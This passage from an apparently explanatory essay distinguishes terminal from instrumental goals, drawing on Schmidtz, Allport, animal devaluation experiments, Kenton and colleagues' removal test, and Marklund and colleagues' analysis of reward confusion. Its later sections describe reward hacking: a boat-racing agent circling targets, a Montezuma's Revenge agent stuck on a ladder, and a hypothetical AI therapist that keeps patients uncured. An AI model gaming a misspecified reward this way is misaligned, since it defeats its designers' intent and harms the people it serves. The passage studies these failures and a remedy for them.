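The fourth step is the most controversial. One could argue that Kate's reason for choosing an end must remain her reason for pursuing it. Schmidtz replies that this is a claim about human psychology, not a matter of definition. He may have cultivated his love of writing to help him get a job at a research university, but it's hardly plausible that he could have no desire to write after he retires.

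Kate can value having a career without that being her aim when she operates. This answers another objection, that a career may be what she is really after because she still values having one. Schmidtz compares her case to that of his parked car, which he values all the time, though securing it becomes a goal only when the brake fails and the car starts to roll downhill.

This reply is less convincing for what Schmidtz calls the overarching maieutic end of finding things to live for. People can always have more or less to live for, so Kate may keep pursuing this end after she has chosen a career and a husband. She might then be devoted to her husband only because he gives her something to live for. Schmidtz imagines her husband dying in a car accident. If her devotion were only a means, she should now drop it and look for someone else. She can't, because she has become devoted to him in particular.

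Devotion that outlasts its usefulness is only weak evidence, since a habit can do the same. A better test is what Kate would have done while her husband was alive. If she would have refused, for his sake, to exchange him for someone who gave her slightly more to live for, then she valued him as more than a source of things to live for.

### From survival to a set of ends

In the simplest version of Schmidtz's model, people just have the overarching end. In another, they start with a biological desire to survive, and finding things to live for strengthens it. A person who wanted only to survive would therefore have a reason to acquire other final ends, since the desire for bare survival is not enough to sustain itself. Schmidtz thus comes close to saying directly that having several final ends can be a means to a single one.

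But in the most developed version, survival stops being the single end that the others serve. As people acquire careers, friends and ideals, they want to survive in order to pursue them, and survival becomes largely a means. Schmidtz compares the original desire to survive to a launching pad, whose purpose is to be left behind. Frankfurt argues that people can't ask how they should live unless they already care about some things. Schmidtz agrees, but replies that these starting points can change.

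An agent that began with one terminal value could therefore have good reason, by the standards of that value, to become an agent with many. It might even stop treating the original value as final. For example, someone who finds things to live for in order to survive may later risk her life for them. Whether the change counts as a success depends on whether the original agent or the one it became is judging.

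The argument gives some support to having final ends besides survival, but much less to having many. Schmidtz warns that people who take on too many projects race from one half-hearted pursuit to another and end up with less to live for. He also worries about a chess grandmaster whose devotion to chess is weakening his ability to care about anything else, and who will have nothing if he tires of it. Yet he also mentions the mathematician Paul Erdős, who had no family, job, hobbies or home to tie him down, lived to 83 and published around 1,500 papers.

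### Does the agent have to forget the reason?

Someone may be healthier if they eat broccoli just for the taste. They can remember the health benefit and still enjoy the taste, and if broccoli turned out to have no effect on their health, they might go on eating it. Likewise, people who choose a career partly because they expect to grow into it don't need to forget that reason. Schmidtz says that people seldom come to love a person or a career through a single act of will, and that they grow into such commitments step by step.

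Remembering a reason is also different from letting it decide each case. Juan can remember why attachments like his do good without asking, each time he visits Linda, whether the visit does good. If he always asked and acted only on the answer, he would be treating her as one way among others to improve the world.

In some cases an agent must keep to the new end even when doing so works against the end it was adopted to serve. Consider a factory owner who wants only boxes of paperclips and can buy steel on credit. The steel would make 10 boxes, and paying for it afterwards would cost the equivalent of 4 boxes. The supplier will deal with the owner only once, cannot enforce payment, and is good at judging who will pay.

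| Owner's terminal values | Does the supplier deliver? | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips only | No | 0 |
| Paperclips, and keeping promises | Yes | 6 |

The owner would do better if they came to value keeping promises for its own sake, and valued it at more than 4 boxes. Their only reason to acquire this value is to get more paperclips. But once the steel arrives, the same reason favors cheating, because a cheat would have 10 boxes and an honest owner 6. If the owner could still drop the new value whenever that meant more paperclips, they would drop it then, and the supplier would foresee this and refuse to deliver. The owner can remember why they took up honesty, but they can't be free to act on that reason when payment is due, so acquiring the new value leaves them with two terminal values.

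The owner wouldn't need a second final end if the law enforced contracts. A penalty of more than 4 boxes for failing to pay would also persuade the supplier, and the owner could go on caring only about paperclips. Ulysses did something similar when he had himself tied to the mast, which kept him safe from the Sirens without changing what he would want when he heard them. But a contract controls only what people do. It could make Kate treat her patients well, but it couldn't make her care about them, and if Schmidtz is right, her happiness in her work depends on caring about them.

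## What happens when a means is treated as an end?

Kate chose surgery as her career because she wanted to settle on one. She came to want surgery for its own sake, and was better off as a result. A means can also become an end without anyone choosing that, and it can remain an end long after it has stopped being useful.

### The banker who misses the sea

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then stop depending on them, which he called *functional autonomy*. He gave the example of a young man who goes to sea to earn a living. Years later he is a wealthy banker with no need of a sailor's wages, but he still longs for the sea. His longing began with a need for money but no longer depends on it.

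Allport thought that motives multiply as people grow up. He was arguing against psychologists who traced every adult interest to a few inborn drives. In William McDougall's theory, for instance, a collector's passion for bric-a-brac, a philanthropist's kindness and a mother's care all drew their energy from the parental instinct. In Allport's examples, a student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and stays absorbed in the subject for life, and a workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job even when careful work costs him money. If Allport is right, someone could start life with very few terminal values and end up with many, without ever deciding to.

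McDougall objected to this kind of theory that if practice turned means into ends, the most practised habits should be the strongest motives, yet few adults get dressed for its own sake. Allport replied that a skill is motivating in itself while people are still mastering it. A learner is eager to drive a car, but an experienced driver usually drives to get somewhere. Art, science and craft keep their appeal because nobody ever finishes perfecting them. Allport conceded in a footnote that some people do go on walking or talking for its own sake, so his reply doesn't fit every case.

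His evidence also mixes valuing something for its own sake with merely continuing to do it. In one experiment he cites, a researcher irritated rats' ears with a chemical. A month after the experiment began, a microscope showed no trace of irritation, but the rats were still cleaning their ears a great deal. In another, molluscs that burrow with the tide kept to the same rhythm for several days in a laboratory without tides. Like the banker, these animals kept doing something after the reason for it had disappeared, but it would be odd to say that a mollusc values burrowing on schedule for its own sake.

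### Taking away the consequences

The natural way to tell whether a goal is a means or an end is to remove its consequences, make sure the agent knows they are gone, and see whether the agent still pursues it. Yudkowsky notes in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that people usually don't drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know the chocolate is gone. Ward and colleagues' test for intentions shows which outcomes an agent intends, but it doesn't separate means from ends, since the coffee robot intends to get both the beans and the coffee.

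Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give a formal version of the removal test. They illustrate their approach with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

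0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3.

Suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times out of four. A mouse that learns this should set off to the left to end up on the right, so it evidently cares where it ends up. To test whether it cares about its position for its own sake, an experimenter can break the link between position and cheese, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it is. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position was only a means. In the model, cheese has no further effects that the experimenter could remove, and the mouse adjusts whenever the cheese moves.

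In general, a variable W is terminal for an agent if two conditions hold:

- the agent still adapts its policy to changes in how W comes about, even after the experimenter cuts off W's effects on everything else;
- the agent stops adapting if its own decision no longer has any effects.

The second condition excludes things that change for reasons unrelated to what they bring about. Because the test looks for adaptation and not just persistence, it can also separate a terminal value from a habit:

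| | Does the agent pursue it when it leads to nothing further? | Does the agent find a new way to get it when the old way fails? |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental goal | No | Yes, while it is useful |
| Terminal value | Yes | Yes |
| Habit | Yes | No |

The banker has a terminal value if he would look for another harbor when his own closed. The mollusc's rhythm looks like a habit.

The result depends on what the experimenter includes in the model. If Kenton and colleagues had left out the cheese, the mouse's position would have looked like a terminal goal. Someone studying a miser could make the same mistake by overlooking the prestige that his gold brings him. The agent must also be able to respond to changes in what its actions do. A thermostat doesn't change its behavior when someone replaces the heater with a cooler, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known.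 Most trained networks are similar, since they would learn a different policy only if retrained. In such cases, Kenton and colleagues therefore count the whole training process as the agent, rather than the finished network.

### A pellet the rat would refuse

Psychologists have run a version of the removal test on animals for decades. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters give it pellets followed by an injection that makes it ill, so it comes to dislike the pellets. They return it to the lever, which now delivers nothing. A rat that was pressing for the pellets presses less. But after long training, a rat may press as much as before, even though it would refuse a pellet.

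*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments on when this happens. Rats can form a habit after about 360 rewarded lever presses when the lever works throughout a long session. But when the lever worked only during a 30-second tone, and the rats earned food in only about half of the tones, they were still pressing for the sake of the food after about 1,054 rewarded presses. They formed a habit if they could earn food in every tone. Bouton's explanation is that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once they can predict the result. If so, an agent is least likely to recheck the means that have always worked.

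These habits need not be permanent. Bouton reports that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make a rat sensitive to the value of the food again, so the rat had not forgotten what the lever was for. The banker's longing, by contrast, would probably persist even if he were reminded how much money he has.

Turner and Balleine (2023) point out in *Stimulus control of habits* that persistence alone doesn't prove a rat has a habit. They trained rats to make two responses, each with its own signal, for the same food. After the food lost its value, the rats kept making the response that matched the signal, which is better evidence that the signal was controlling their behavior.

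People are harder to test. In several studies, volunteers pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Most didn't change how they pressed afterwards, even after just one day of training, and some researchers concluded that the task creates habits quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many volunteers still had a reason to press, perhaps because they weren't completely full or wanted the snack for later. The team repeated the experiment with 107 students, using money instead of food and turning one of the two gains into a loss. This time most students changed how they pressed, and those who seemed to act out of habit were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

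Another standard test reverses the link between action and reward, so that pressing prevents the reward. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports that this test doesn't reveal habits in people either. Some behavior that looks like a means without an end may therefore still serve an end that the experimenter didn't remove.

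### One step from the goal

An agent that values a means for its own sake can do more damage than one with a habit, because it will look for ways to get more of it. Marklund and colleagues use an environment with three states to show how bad this can be:

- a *waiting state* with a reward of 0, which the agent can leave with only a small probability, ε, at each step;
- a *middle state* with a reward of −1, where the agent can stay or move on;
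- a *goal state* with a large reward, M, from which the agent returns to the waiting state.

Suppose M = 20 and ε = 0.01. The agent waits 100 steps on average, then spends one step in the middle state and one at the goal. A full cycle takes 102 steps and earns −1 + 20 = 19, so the agent averages 19/102, or about 0.19 per step. This is the best possible average. The worst is −1 per step, which the agent gets by staying in the middle state.

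Suppose a designer notices that the agent always passes through the middle state on its way to the goal, and mistakenly gives that state a reward of 1. Under this new reward, cycling earns 21/102, or about 0.21, per step, while staying in the middle state earns 1. An agent that maximizes the new reward will go to the middle state and stay there forever, always one step from the goal, and get the worst possible result under the true reward.

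A much smaller error would be enough. If the designer gives the middle state a reward of m, staying there seems better than cycling when

m > (m + 20)/102

which is true when m is more than 20/101, or about 0.2. That is only 1% of the reward for reaching the goal.

### How much confusion is too much?

Marklund and colleagues describe the designer's error as a mixture of reward and value, where a state's value includes what it makes possible later. If r is the true reward and V is the value function, a mistaken reward r̂ *conflates* the two to degree β when

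c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V

for some β above 0 and at most 1. The numbers c (which must be positive) and k only change the scale, so they don't affect which policy is best.

In this example, V is the total reward the agent can expect beyond its long-run average. The table measures it from the waiting state:

| State | True reward | Value | Mixture with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
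| Middle | −1 | 18.63 | 0.96 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.81 | 19.98 |

The middle state is nearly as valuable as the goal because an agent that has reached it has finished its long wait. Mixing 10% of the value into the reward hardly changes the reward for the goal, but turns the middle state's penalty into a reward of almost 1. About 6% is enough to make the agent stay in the middle state.

The paper's Theorem 1 generalizes this. Suppose the degree of conflation is at least some fixed β\* > 0, whatever M and ε are. Then, for large enough M and small enough ε, every policy that maximizes the average mistaken reward has a true average reward of −1. The proof uses M > 9/β\*² and ε < β\*/3. For β\* = 0.1, this means M > 900, although the table shows that 20 can be enough.

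The theorem covers only this environment. It assumes that the agent finds the best policy for the mistaken reward, and that the error is exactly a mixture of this kind. Marklund and colleagues think that this definition is probably too strict for real cases, but they expect similar trouble wherever an environment has two features:

- some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often;
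- other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can spend a lot of time in them.

The error in the example would be harmless without the first feature. If the agent could always leave the waiting state after one step, cycling would earn 21/3 = 7 per step under the mistaken reward, far more than the 1 it could get by staying in the middle state. The error would also be harmless if the agent couldn't stay in the middle state. This helps explain how a built-in dislike of thirst could be useful to the agents in section 6, whose designers had also tested many alternatives.

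### Where the mistaken reward comes from

Designers sometimes reward a means on purpose, to speed up learning. Marklund and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which the designers rewarded the agent for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly, without finishing the race.

An AI system can also make this mistake when it learns a reward function from people's choices. Suppose people compare pairs of single steps from the same state and tend to prefer the one that leads to the more valuable state. A common learning method assumes they are comparing only rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and comparisons that connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1). In the three-state environment with ε = 0.01, the agent then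 gets stuck in the middle whenever M is more than about 1.01.

Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent has to climb a ladder to reach a key. An agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that treats people who compulsively wash their hands. Human therapists first ask such patients to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer. A system that learned to value these short successes might keep producing them and never cure anyone, since a cured patient would stop coming.

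One remedy is to base shaping rewards on progress instead of position, as in section 6. Andrew Ng and colleagues published a method of this kind in 1999. In the three-state example, the designer could add a bonus equal to the change in value at each step. The agent would gain 18.63 on entering the middle state, nothing for staying there, and 1.19 on reaching the goal. It would lose 19.81 on returning to the waiting state. Apart from rounding, the bonuses cancel over a full cycle, so cycling remains the best policy.

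### Do goals differ only in how hard they are to replace?

Some writers on AI doubt that terminal and instrumental goals are different kinds of thing. They compare goals to genes. Plants' genes for making chlorophyll have changed very little, and other genes have evolved in ways that help pass the chlorophyll genes on. One could call the chlorophyll genes "terminal" and the others "instrumental", but only because the chlorophyll genes came early and other genes came to depend on them, so replacing them now would break too much.

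On this view, people's goals develop in the same way. A child starts with a few goals and finds strategies for achieving them. Those strategies become goals themselves, and the child develops further strategies to serve them. Some goals have more control over others, and some are harder to replace, but none is terminal in any deeper sense.

This is a good description of how functional autonomy might work, but something can be hard to replace without being wanted for its own sake. A paperclip maximizer might have almost no substitute for electricity because all its machines run on it, yet it would stop seeking electricity as soon as that no longer helped it make paperclips. Conversely, someone humming a tune may enjoy it for its own sake and be just as happy with a different tune a minute later. Long use also doesn't always turn a means into an end. Many people do a job for decades without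 coming to love it, while others love an activity the first time they try it.

Some wants are plainly terminal. Someone who likes the taste of chocolate may still want it even when they know they would be healthier without it. Someone who eats spinach only for their health would have no reason to keep eating it if it stopped being healthy. The removal test distinguishes these wants by whether they persist without a further benefit, regardless of how they began.

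The distinction allows for degrees, because people often want something both as a means and as an end. Suppose a miser's gold coin would buy goods worth 10 to him, but he won't part with it for less than 14. If the two reasons add up, 10 of the coin's worth to him is instrumental and 4 is terminal. If the coin stopped buying anything, he would still give up as much as 4 to keep it. The proportions can vary from one miser to another, but only the instrumental part depends on what the coin can buy.

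It can also be unclear how long to wait before deciding that a means has become an end, since even a sensible agent with one terminal value won't recheck all its means every day. Suppose a means has a 1% chance each day of becoming useless, the agent loses one unit of value for each day it spends on a useless means, and each check uses half a unit. The agent then does best to check about every ten days, so it will sometimes pursue a useless means for a week or more, although it would stop at once if it knew the means was useless.

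### Goals that change with the situation

Another challenge comes from how learning works. Training strengthens whatever processes led to success in each kind of situation, so a learner may end up with many partial goals that are active at different times and change as it meets new situations. For example, someone who has learned to be kind and not to steal may find that they can't use these rules to choose which charity to support. They might adopt a general principle, such as doing the most good, and then limit it where it conflicts with the rules they already had, without any fixed terminal value directing the process.

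If real learners are like this, the paperclip maximizer is a poor model of them, but they can still want some things for their own sake and others as means. Someone may want company in the evening and solitude in the morning, each for its own sake, and we can apply the removal test at either time. Goals that seem to shift may also be means to an end that stays the same. The foraging animal in section 4 changed its attitude to risk, but its end was always survival. If it knew it would survive the night whether or not it ate, it would lose interest in food, while an animal that also valued eating for its own sake would not.

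People who expect advanced AI systems to have fixed goals reply that an agent that can change itself tends to stabilize its shifting goals. Whatever the agent wants now, it will usually get more of it if its later selves want the same thing. They compare such an agent to a woman who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. The woman has reason to chain up the werewolf, and the werewolf has reason to resist. Both might do better to compromise than to waste effort fighting. Even if this argument is right, it doesn't show that the agent would end up with only one terminal value, because a compromise would probably include some of what each wants.
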